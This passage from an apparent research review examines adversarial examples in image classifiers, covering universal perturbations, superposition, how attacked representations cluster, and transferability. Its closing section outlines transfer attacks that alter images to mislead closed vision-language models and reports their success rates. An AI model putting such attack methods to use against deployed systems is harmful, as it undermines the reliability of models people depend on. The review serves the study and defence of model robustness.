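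Robust features probably account for some, but not all, of the signal in universal perturbations. With fixed targets and an L∞ budget, accuracy was 19.1%, below the 26.5% for random targets but still well above chance.

Cosines alone can miss similarities between perturbations, because the same recognisable pattern can give a cosine near zero if it appears in different places. Park and colleagues made several universal perturbations towards "feline" from different starting points. The perturbations looked alike, even after the researchers added a penalty to make the network respond to each one differently. The small cosines in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' earlier experiment therefore don't show that the content of universal perturbations is diverse.

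The part of a perturbation that works on most images seems to contain only a small fraction of what a network can learn about the target class. Averaging perturbations to find their shared direction, as in the earlier worked example, could therefore miss most of the useful features. But this is an inference, because a universal perturbation is optimised separately and isn't an average of ordinary ones.

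### How many adversarial examples are specific to one network?

Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks find features and how often they find what they call "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They averaged the class probabilities from these four, once for the original and once for the adversarial example. They then computed

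score = (distance between the two averages) / (typical distance for unaltered images of the source and target classes)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. A score of 0 means that the perturbation barely changes the other networks' output, and a score of 1 means that it changes their output as much as replacing the original with a real image of the target class would.

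They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted L∞ PGD and scored only the examples that changed its label.

| Budget | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Successful examples scoring below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Successful examples scoring below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
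| Successful examples scoring below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

The share of successful examples that hardly affected the other networks fell from nearly two-thirds at the smallest budget, 1/255, to almost none at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that quirks often take less distortion to exploit than features do, but that attacks mostly use features once the budget allows it. However, two-thirds of the images were still correctly classified at 1/255, so the scores for that budget describe only the images that were easiest to attack.

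Another limitation is that the score measures how much the other networks' answers change, but not whether they change towards the target class. A perturbation towards "dog" that made all four networks answer "frog" could get a high score without carrying any features of dogs.

An adversarially trained network needed much larger perturbations. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its accuracy was still 61.6%, and 36.6% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.10. That share fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

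Crawford and colleagues then tested how fragile the two kinds of example were. They made ordinary PGD examples with a budget of 16/255, and non-transferring ones with Nakkiran's method. They applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training, then checked how the attacked network labelled the results. Of the ordinary examples, 95.1% kept their target label and 4.5% returned to the source label. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples kept their target label, and 85.7% returned to the source.

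This suggests that network-specific examples sit in areas so narrow that a small change to the image can move them out. But these examples came from an attack designed not to affect other networks. The low-scoring examples that ordinary PGD finds at 1/255 may be less fragile.

Sharpness-aware minimisation provides better evidence that the two kinds have different causes. This training method favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 3/255, it reduced the share of successful examples scoring below 0.10 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the smallest L2 perturbation that changed the network's features stayed at an average of 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. The method therefore removed many network-specific weaknesses but left the features about as fragile as before.

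Features can also become fragile again when the training data seem to contain only robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues modified CIFAR-10 images to keep only the features an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained normally on these images classified 48.2% of images correctly under attacks with an L2 norm of at most 0.25, compared with 4.5% for one trained on the original images.

When Crawford and colleagues attacked such a network with an L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Only 9.6% of the successful examples scored below 0.10, so network-specific quirks can't be the main reason for the drop. The researchers conclude that the network had found non-robust features in the supposedly robust images.

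### Overlapping features could produce both kinds

Two recent papers propose a mechanism inside the network. A layer with 512 dimensions can have at most 512 perpendicular directions. If the network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Increasing one feature then slightly increases others.

Suppose that an attacker can raise each feature by at most 0.05. Raising the target feature directly gains 0.05. But if 100 unrelated features each have a cosine of 0.1 with the target's direction, raising all of them adds

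100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5

which is ten times as much. The resulting perturbation would consist mostly of features that have nothing to do with the target class. Whether it also fools another network depends on whether the same features overlap there.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on the small linear networks described earlier, this time with seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs for different classes were unrelated, each network arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in pairs that tended to appear together, the arrangements were more alike, and 33% transferred. When a pattern connected all seven classes in a circle, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred.

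These results suggest that the same mechanism can produce both network-specific perturbations, when the overlaps depend on the random starting weights, and widely shared ones, when the data determine the overlaps. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attacks produced an adversarial example.

In vision transformers trained on real images, the overlaps between classes were also similar from one training run to the next, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. "Cat" was relatively close to "dog", for example. However, this result covers only the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues also claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it causes all vulnerability.

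Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When fewer features were active at once, the networks packed more features into the same space and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this overlap, so superposition and robustness seemed to influence each other.

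For larger networks, the evidence covers only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, not the effect of superposition on robustness. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, but could not change superposition directly. They estimated it by training sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time. The more robust networks' activations were easier to rebuild, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because activations that vary in fewer ways would also be easier to rebuild.

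In the same study, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images in the last group of layers, which fits the idea that attacks combine many small effects. Single-step attacks barely increased the number of active features in those layers.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain the relabelling experiment too, because perturbations would contain overlapping combinations of computations that are useful on real images. They didn't test this, but someone could by repeating the relabelling experiment on Stevinson and colleagues' three kinds of data. If the explanation is right, the new network's accuracy on unaltered inputs should rise with the transfer rate.

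## Inside the network, do they group by target class, source class or attack method?

In a network's early layers, adversarial examples group mostly by source class. By the last hidden layer, a strong targeted attack has usually moved them to where the network puts ordinary images of the target class. The attack method affects how far they move. Attacks designed to find the smallest successful perturbation often leave their examples closer to images of the source class, even near the output.

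### What the last layer makes inevitable

A network's last step is a linear classifier applied to the last hidden layer's representation, h. An attack that gets the label "dog" must have moved h to where the score for "dog" is highest, so some grouping by target class at this layer is close to guaranteed. We learn more from how early in the network the grouping appears and whether the adversarial examples differ from real members of the target class.

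How tight the group is depends on where the network puts each class. If training continues long after a network has fitted all its training labels, the last layer tends towards a very regular arrangement called neural collapse. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, define it by four properties:

1. All the training images of a class have almost the same representation, the class mean.
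2. The class means are equally far from their overall average, and the angles between them are equal and as wide as possible. With ten classes, the cosine between any two is −1/9.
3. Each class's weight vector in the final linear step points in the same direction as its class mean.
4. The network's label is the class with the nearest mean.

Suppose every pair of class means is 1 apart, and an attack moves each representation a fraction λ of the way from the source mean to the target mean. The label changes at the halfway point. Two examples with the same target but different sources then end up 1 − λ apart, and two with the same source but different targets end up λ apart. The last column below gives the share of the examples' total variance that comes from the target class, treating source and target as independent.

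| λ | Same target, different sources | Same source, different targets | Variance due to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 52% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 69% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 90% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |

Examples from an attack that barely succeeds therefore cluster by source almost as much as by target. They form clear groups by target only if the attack continues well past the boundary. Real representations don't move in perfectly straight lines, but this simple model fits several of the results below.

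### Groups around the target's centre

Joe and colleagues reported clusters of adversarial representations in an MNIST experiment. They trained a network to turn each digit into ten numbers and gave each class a fixed centre, with a 1 in that class's position and 0 in the other nine. Training pulled the outputs for each class towards its centre, and the network labelled new images by the nearest centre. The researchers then ran targeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.3, starting from digits of every class except the target.

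In a t-SNE plot, the adversarial examples formed their own groups near the centre of their target class, overlapping the groups of unaltered digits. Joe and colleagues had not expected this, because the original digits came from many classes that look nothing like the target.

The attack was designed to minimise the distance to the target class's centre, so it is less surprising that the adversarial examples appear close to that centre in the plot. The evidence for separate groups is also weak, because t-SNE can make groups look distinct when they barely differ.

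Joe and colleagues found similar overlaps in an ordinary classifier and in three existing detection methods. The ordinary classifier is a useful check because its training doesn't fix the class centres in advance. But these results are plots too, so they don't measure how much the groups overlap.

Su and colleagues provide better evidence that targeted attacks reach the middle of the target's group. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until the classes collapsed, then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Untargeted attacks destroyed the regular arrangement, possibly because they send uneven numbers of images to each class, so the researchers also ran targeted attacks with equal numbers per class. The representations from these attacks landed almost exactly on the target's mean, giving a λ close to 1.

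Su and colleagues describe this closeness in terms of angles, so the adversarial representations could still be longer or shorter than the real ones. They also attacked images that the network had trained on. The representations of new images are usually more spread out, and the match may be less close for them.

In adversarially trained networks, the perturbed training images stayed near the mean of their true class. We would expect this if grouping by target is simply a result of the attack succeeding.

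### How early does the target class take over?

Su and colleagues also looked at earlier layers, labelling each adversarial example by the nearest class mean, computed from the representations of unaltered images. In the early layers, this gave a substantial share of adversarial examples their correct class, even though the full network mislabelled them. The advantage disappeared in later layers. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) reports the same trend for nearest-neighbour classification, whose accuracy on adversarial inputs drops with depth.

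Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, compared how adversarial examples from four kinds of untargeted attack progress through three small networks, two trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They picked pairs of classes with about 100 adversarial examples each, such as 4s that the network labelled as 9s. At each layer, they found each example's nearest neighbours among the training images of those two classes and counted how many belonged to the correct class.

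Almost every attack began with mostly correct neighbours, but the attacks differed in the deeper layers:

| Attack | Average L2 length on CIFAR-10 | Neighbours in the deeper layers |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, within an L∞ budget | 1.46 | Almost all from the wrong class in two of the three networks |
| One pixel at a time until the label changes | 2.19 | Slightly more from the wrong class |
| Smallest L1 perturbation | 0.29 | Often more from the correct class |
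| Smallest L2 perturbation (Carlini–Wagner) | 0.21 | Often more from the correct class |

These differences may come from when each attack stops. PGD keeps raising the loss as far as its budget allows, while the others stop once the label changes or search for the smallest change that works. That would leave their examples just past the boundary, with a λ only slightly above 0.5. Pócoš and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The length of the perturbation doesn't explain the differences, because the one-pixel-at-a-time attack made longer perturbations than PGD but had less effect on the neighbours.

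In a second analysis, Pócoš and colleagues measured how far each adversarial example was from the training images of the two classes, converting the results back to pixel space so that they could compare layers of different sizes. Examples moved gradually towards the wrong class in the fully connected MNIST network, but moved mostly in the last few hidden layers of the two convolutional networks.

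*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also found sudden changes. It measures how much each layer amplifies the difference between an original x and its altered version x′:

‖z_{k+1}(x′) − z_{k+1}(x)‖ / ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖

Here z_k(x) is the representation of x at layer k. If the difference has a length of 2 at one layer and 10 at the next, the ratio is 5. Unusually large ratios were much more frequent for attacks than for harmless changes to the images, and they were concentrated at a few layers, so those layers do not simply amplify every change equally. But the ratio does not measure direction, so a large jump need not be towards the target class.

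### Do they differ from real members of the target class?

An adversarial example can get the same label as real members of the target class and still be represented very differently inside the network. With ten classes, the network's probabilities depend on at most nine directions in the last hidden layer. If that layer has 512 dimensions, a representation can move in the other 503 without changing the output. An adversarial "dog" could therefore match real dogs in the nine directions and differ greatly from them in the rest.

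*Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) compares an adversarial MNIST digit with its original and with the average activations for the digits 0 and 9. In the convolutional layer where the adversarial digit first moved far from its original, the changes in four units matched the difference between the two class averages. Several other units also changed strongly, though they seemed to play no part in distinguishing the classes. This is only one image, but it fits the idea that attacks also disturb parts of the representation that have little to do with the target.

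*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) compared the pathways that 400 sets of CIFAR images took through a network's layers. Each set had an original, an adversarial version from a single-step attack and a real image of the target class. The adversarial pathways gradually moved away from the original and towards the target, but substantial differences remained. The adversarial image was further from the real target image than the original was, even though the network gave the adversarial and target images the same label.

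That result seems to conflict with Su and colleagues' experiment, where the representations landed almost exactly on the target's mean. But the two studies used different attacks and measures. A single step usually moves an image less deeply into the target's region than ten steps of PGD, and pathways can differ in ways that don't affect the class scores.

There is more evidence that adversarial examples differ from ordinary images somewhere inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) trained a separate autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, on each of several hidden layers. Adversarial examples deviated from the normal pattern of representations, most clearly in the deepest layers. Using UMAP plots and a numerical measure, Pócoš and colleagues found that adversarial examples were mixed in with unaltered test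 images in most layers, but the mixing decreased with depth.

So adversarial examples are closest to the target class in the deepest layers, where they are also easiest to tell apart from ordinary images. Both can be true because closeness to the target class depends on a few directions, while telling them apart can depend on all the others. Joe and colleagues' network had only ten dimensions, which left almost no other directions in which adversarial examples could differ from ordinary images. This may be one reason the groups in their main plot overlapped.

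None of this proves that the differences are the same for every example. Adversarial "dogs" could form one compact group beside the real dogs, or each could deviate in a different direction, so that together they form a loose shell around the real dogs rather than a separate cluster.

### Source class and related classes

When an attacker doesn't choose a target, the source class strongly influences which class the image ends up in. Pócoš and colleagues found that unaltered images were, on average, already closer to the class the attack would later reach than to the other wrong classes.

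Steinberg and Munro saw a similar pattern in their CIFAR-10 plots of the last hidden layer. For unaltered images, vehicles lay on one side and animals on the other, with airplanes and birds connecting the two sides in the middle. After a single-step attack, many airplanes lay between the airplane and bird groups. Automobiles spread evenly through the truck group, and birds scattered more widely than either. Because the attacks were untargeted, the plots can't separate the effect of the source class from that of the new label.

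*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021), the largest study of related classes, looked at labels instead of representations. It started with 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, and used them to make 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one attacked. In 71% of cases, the wrong class that this second network predicted was among its top five predictions for the original photograph.

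Errors also tended to stay within groups of related classes. The last column, calculated from the number of classes in each group, shows what would happen if errors were spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

| Original photograph | Classes in group | Errors that stay in the group | If errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Reptile | 36 | 62.8% | 3.5% |
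| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Arachnid | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% |

The canine figure is the highest partly because ImageNet has so many dog breeds. The arachnid rate is about 65 times what an even spread would give, while the canine rate is less than seven times.

The attacks pushed each image towards a selected class on the first network, but Ozbulak and colleagues counted any wrong label from the second network as a success. If the selected classes were spread widely over ImageNet, the second network's predictions followed the source class more than the attacker's target. The attacks were also strong, with an L∞ budget of 38/255 for PGD. An adversarial example may therefore belong with its target class in the network that the attacker used and with classes related to its source class in another.

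### Attack method

Steinberg and Munro's plots also show some airplanes that became "ships" under more than one attack. The single-step attack put these airplanes at the left edge of the ship group, and a ten-step attack with the same budget put them at the right edge. The source class and new label were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

The Carlini–Wagner attack left most airplanes just outside the airplane group. When Steinberg and Munro used UMAP, the ordinary image nearest to an adversarial one had the adversarial label in 86% of cases for the single-step attack but only 35% for Carlini–Wagner, compared with the 99.5% mentioned earlier for the ten-step attack. This matches what Pócoš and colleagues found. A two-dimensional plot is less of a concern when a count of neighbours in the full representation agrees with it.

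*Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes DeClaW, a system trained to recognise which attack produced an image. The researchers applied 11 attacks to CIFAR-10 images and collected 40,960 activations per image from one layer near the end of the network. They reduced the activations to 176 statistics, such as how many were unusually high or low, and trained a second network on these to name the attack or recognise an unaltered image.

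The second network often confused some attacks with each other, so Manohar-Alers and colleagues merged those it confused more than about a quarter of the time. This raised its accuracy to 93.5%. They describe the change as reducing twelve categories to six, but they list seven, made up of six groups of attacks and the unaltered images. One group contains six attacks, including Carlini–Wagner and two others that look for small perturbations. The other five attacks each have their own group.

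The groups don't correspond neatly to families of attack. Two versions of Auto-PGD that differed only in their loss fell into different groups. PGD and the very similar ten-step method that Steinberg and Munro used also fell into separate groups. DeClaW may therefore be separating attacks by settings such as the loss or the size of the perturbation more than by method.

The researchers also formed these groups from the second network's mistakes, not from distances between representations. Most of the statistics are counts and totals that ignore which activations were high, so they discard much of the information about class. The result is good evidence that attacks leave recognisable traces inside the network, but it doesn't show whether those traces are stronger than the effect of the target class.

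The clearest groups by attack method come from perturbations, not representations. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, attacked a face-recognition system with seven gradient-based methods. They sorted the perturbations into seven groups without using attack labels, using k-means, which divides vectors into a chosen number of groups by distance. Three groups each contained perturbations from a single attack, and a fourth was 98.6% PGD. The remaining three were mixtures of the same three attacks.

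Wang and colleagues emphasise the mixing because they were looking for similarities that a detector could use. But four of the seven groups were nearly pure, which is strong evidence that many attacks have their own style of noise. An attack can have its own style even when it fails. At the budget of 5/255 that they used in their main experiments, every attack they measured fooled the system less than 2% of the time. If the k-means test used the same budget, most of the perturbations it grouped had failed.

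### Which factor explains most?

For a strong targeted attack on an ordinary network, the target class probably explains most of the grouping in the last hidden layer. The best evidence is the experiment by Su and colleagues, because they chose the targets and used equal numbers for each class. Their results and the neighbour counts from Pócoš and colleagues both indicate that the source class explains more in early layers. With untargeted attacks, the source class largely determines the new label, so it is impossible to say how much each contributes to the grouping.

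The attack method seems to matter mainly because it determines how far past the boundary an example goes. It may also have a separate effect, but testing this would require comparing attacks that reach the target class with equal confidence. Otherwise two attacks could look different only because one stopped sooner.

None of these studies varied the source class, target class and attack method independently and measured distances between the resulting representations. Researchers could do this by using the controls described earlier, such as pushing each CIFAR-10 image towards all nine wrong classes, and also matching the attacks for confidence. They could then calculate, at every layer, how much of the variance comes from each factor and how much from the original photograph.

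The same data would show whether the adversarial examples for a target class form one group or nine smaller ones, one for each source class. In the simple model above, a λ of 0.75 gives nine separate points for each target, each a quarter of the way from the target to its source. A plot coloured by target class would show these as a single cluster.

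## Does shared structure help attackers?

Shared structure helps most when an attacker can't inspect the network or has many images to alter. An attacker who can inspect an undefended network gains little from it, because attacks on individual images already succeed almost every time.

Perturbations can share structure across images or across networks, and neither implies the other. A universal perturbation works on most images but may work only on the network it was made for. A perturbation made for one photograph may make a dozen networks misclassify it, yet have no effect when added to any other photograph.

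### What reuse saves

If an attacker can inspect the network, the best perturbation for each image is at least as good as any universal one with the same size limit, because the attacker could always choose the universal one. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, universal perturbations with an L2 limit of 2,000 changed the labels of 82% to 90% of new images, depending on the network. A per-image attack needs only about a fortieth of that size for most images.

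A universal perturbation saves computation because applying it to a new image takes one addition, whereas a per-image attack has to calculate gradients repeatedly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 100 attacks, uses 10 gradient steps per image for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

But making the universal perturbation also takes computation. The algorithm solves up to one small optimisation problem per training image on each pass through the data. With 10,000 images and five passes, that could be as many as 50,000 problems, so an attacker with only a few hundred images to alter might need less computation to attack each one separately.

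An attacker who wants to choose which wrong answer a model gives needs a new universal perturbation for each target. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, which first learns a starting perturbation from many different targets. From there, 50 optimization steps on a new target worked about as well as 300 steps from scratch, or better. Since the same starting point helps with every target, some of the structure that these perturbations use is probably shared across targets.

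### How far one perturbation carries over

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried each universal perturbation on networks it was not made for. Each perturbation changes a pixel value by at most 10 levels. Each row below gives the percentages of new images whose label one perturbation changed.

| Made for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
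| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 84.0 | 50.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 78.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 93.3 | 74.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 48.4 | 71.8 | 93.7 |

On average, each perturbation changed 84% of labels on the network it was made for and 52% on the others. Both figures are far above the 10% for random vectors on CaffeNet, though those vectors may have been only about half as long. Perturbations transferred best between similar designs, with a rate of 73% between VGG-16 and VGG-19. Transfer wasn't symmetrical. The VGG-16 perturbation changed 56.5% of GoogLeNet's labels, while the GoogLeNet perturbation changed only 39.2% of VGG-16's.

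These figures count any change of label, even if two networks give the same image different wrong labels. The table is therefore evidence that networks share weaknesses, but not that they share the structure of particular target classes.

Per-image attacks can transfer less well than this. The table below shows error rates from the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. All the adversarial examples were generated using a ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 16/255.

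| Untargeted attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps, with momentum and averaged gradients | 100.0% | 84.7% | 64.3% | 25.2% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on ResNet-50 but makes the examples less effective on every other network tested, likely because the extra steps exploit details specific to ResNet-50. The attack in the last row averages the gradient over several nearby points at each step. This may remove some of those details, much as averaging many perturbations removes the parts specific to each image.

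The universal perturbation for ResNet-152 changed 47.0% of VGG-16's labels with a smaller budget than the basic ten-step attack, which had a success rate of 36.5%. A universal perturbation may transfer better because it can't depend on the details of one image. But the two experiments used different source networks and different definitions of success, so the comparison is only suggestive. The attack in the last row did far better than either, although its budget was also larger than the universal perturbation's.

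### Why is a chosen error harder to transfer?

Liu, Chen and colleagues were the first to test whether target labels transfer between large networks, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly and gave each a target label far in meaning from its true one. They then made adversarial images by attacking one network at a time and tested them on the other four.

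The other networks misclassified the untargeted examples in 61% to 95% of cases. They gave the targeted examples the target label in only 0% to 4% of cases, and larger perturbations didn't help. The perturbations were already large, with a root mean square change of about 23 levels, compared with the maximum of 16 allowed by an L∞ budget of 16/255.

An attacker who wants any error only has to push the true class below one of the 999 others, while an attacker who wants a specific wrong label has to raise it above all 999. Suppose that two networks both give a photograph of a husky a score of 10 for "husky", 9 for "malamute" and 0 for "fire truck". On the network the attacker used, the perturbation lowers "husky" by 8 and raises "fire truck" by 16, so the scores become 2, 9 and 16. If only a quarter of each change carries over to the second network, its scores are 8, 9 and 4, and it wrongly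 labels the photograph "malamute" instead of "fire truck". This fits the finding by Ozbulak and colleagues that the wrong label on a second network is usually one that it already ranked highly for the original image.

The boundaries around the true class also seem similar in different networks. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an MNIST digit has to move in the direction of an attack before each of two networks changes its label. The distance averaged 1.64 for the network they attacked, and the distances for the two networks differed by an average of 0.32. A perturbation 20% longer than the minimum is therefore typically enough to fool both. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions between two ordinary digits, so this similarity isn't specific to attacks.

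However, adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues built a version of MNIST on which a linear model and a quadratic model were both accurate and both vulnerable, but the attacks did not transfer between them.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they plotted the labels five networks gave across a two-dimensional slice of image space through one photograph. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline for all five, but further from the photograph the networks gave different labels. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels on the slice, which helps explain why a single step along the gradient rarely reaches a chosen class.

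They then attacked four networks at once, using the average of their probabilities, and tested the examples on the fifth. The target label now transferred in 11% of cases for GoogLeNet, 24% for VGG-16 and 38% to 46% for three ResNets. The root mean square change also rose to about 30 levels. The ResNets may have been the most vulnerable partly because the four networks used to attack each one included the other two. For untargeted attacks, the same method caused errors at least 94% of the time with a change of only about 17 levels.

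Target structure can carry over even to a system with different labels. Liu and colleagues submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They subjectively judged that 18% of the targeted examples made on four networks got labels close in meaning to the target, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. For a picture of a dog sled altered to be classified as "rosehip", Clarifai's labels included "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) also found that targeted attacks can work when the two models have no classes in common. The networks must therefore have in common something about the content of a class as well as the location of its boundary.

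### Slightly robust source networks

Liu and colleagues found low rates partly because of the networks they attacked. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made targeted examples on several versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and the others with adversarial training at different L2 budgets. They attacked 1,000 photographs with random target classes, using 300 steps and an L∞ budget of 16/255.

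| Network tested | Ordinary source | Source trained with L2 budget 0.1 | Source trained with L2 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The first three networks in the table are convolutional. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with text. Attacks transferred best to the convolutional networks when the source network had a little adversarial training. Springer and colleagues suggest that a network with more adversarial training ignores many fragile features that ordinary networks use, so attacks designed against it leave those features unchanged.

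The choice of loss also affects transfer rates. With an ordinary source and the usual cross-entropy loss, the rate for VGG-16 was only 9.6%. Cross-entropy hardly changes once the target's probability is close to 1, whereas the attacks in the table maximise the target's raw score, which can keep rising. Low transfer rates can therefore come from a weak attack as well as from a lack of shared structure.

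Springer and colleagues also tested whether the networks share many features or only a few fragile ones. They altered 990 photographs so that the source network's representation of each matched its representation of a chosen target image, and repeated this for ten targets. They then measured the cosine similarity between the altered photographs and their targets in the representations of other networks. For VGG-16, the average was 0.33 with an ordinary source, 0.53 with a slightly robust one and 0.33 with a very robust one. For ViT, it was 0.07 with the ordinary source and 0.20 with the slightly robust one. Unrelated images can also have similar representations, so the differences between sources are more informative than the cosines themselves.

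This result qualifies the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that different networks tend to learn the same non-robust features. Springer and colleagues conclude that two ordinary networks may share only a few highly vulnerable features, while a slightly robust network shares many features with every network they tested. In t-SNE plots of the second network's representations, images altered using a slightly robust network grouped by target class, but those altered using an ordinary network mostly did not. Images that group by target in one network therefore may not do so in another.

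### Matching the whole target class

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, used real images of the target class instead of its label. They trained a generator, a network that takes any image and produces a perturbation for it. The generator learns to make the attacked network respond to altered images as it does to real images of the target. Its main loss is

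L = KL(P′ ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P′)

where P′ stands for the network's outputs on altered images, Q for its outputs on real target images, and KL for a measure of how much two distributions differ. A real fire truck might raise the score for "ambulance" as well, for example, and the generator would try to reproduce that whole pattern.

With an L∞ budget of 16/255, these were the average success rates over ten target classes when they tested each method on a wide ResNet:

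| Network used for the attack | PGD | Best other per-image attack | Best earlier generator | Naseer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 32.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 46.0% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.9% | 15.1% | 69.3% | 78.3% |

A generator trained on paintings did almost as well as one trained on photographs, reaching 75.9% with ResNet-50 as the source network. The method also worked with a network trained without class labels, where it did better than earlier generators that depended on labels. Both results suggest that networks share features of the target class that don't depend much on the original images or on one classifier's decision boundaries. Adversarially trained networks mostly don't share this weakness. The rate dropped to 0.6% on a ResNet-50 trained with an L∞ budget of 1/255.

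However, the per-image attacks in this comparison seem to have been weak. Naseer and colleagues report 19.4% for the best per-image attack and 81.6% for their generator on examples made on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121. Springer and colleagues tested an attack with the same loss on the same pair of designs and got 59.3%, and their raw-score loss gave 77.9%. The images and targets differed, but much of the generator's apparent advantage probably comes from how the per-image attack was run. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that some published attacks fail to beat older ones under the same settings.

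Training a generator also takes a lot of compute. Each generator targets one class and produces a million perturbations during training, from 20 passes over 50,000 images. An attacker who wants to target all 1,000 ImageNet classes therefore needs 1,000 generators.

### Transfer between architectures and to vision-language models

Convolutional networks share less with transformers than with each other. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that untargeted attacks made on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, succeed much less often on a vision transformer than attacks made on the transformer do on Inception-v3.

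Newer attacks have narrowed this gap. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches over the compressed codes of a network that encodes and reconstructs images, rather than over pixels. This favours smooth, large-scale changes. Its untargeted examples, made on three convolutional networks, fooled unseen convolutional networks and transformers 90% to 98% of the time on average.

Most recent work on targeted transfer is about vision-language models (also called multimodal large language models, or MLLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. The target is usually an image instead of a class. The attacker alters a source image until several open image encoders represent it similarly to the target image, then asks a closed model to describe the altered image. The attack succeeds if the description is similar enough to a description of the target.

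*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026) reported success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reported an average success rate of 66.7% on five closed models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for the strongest earlier attack.

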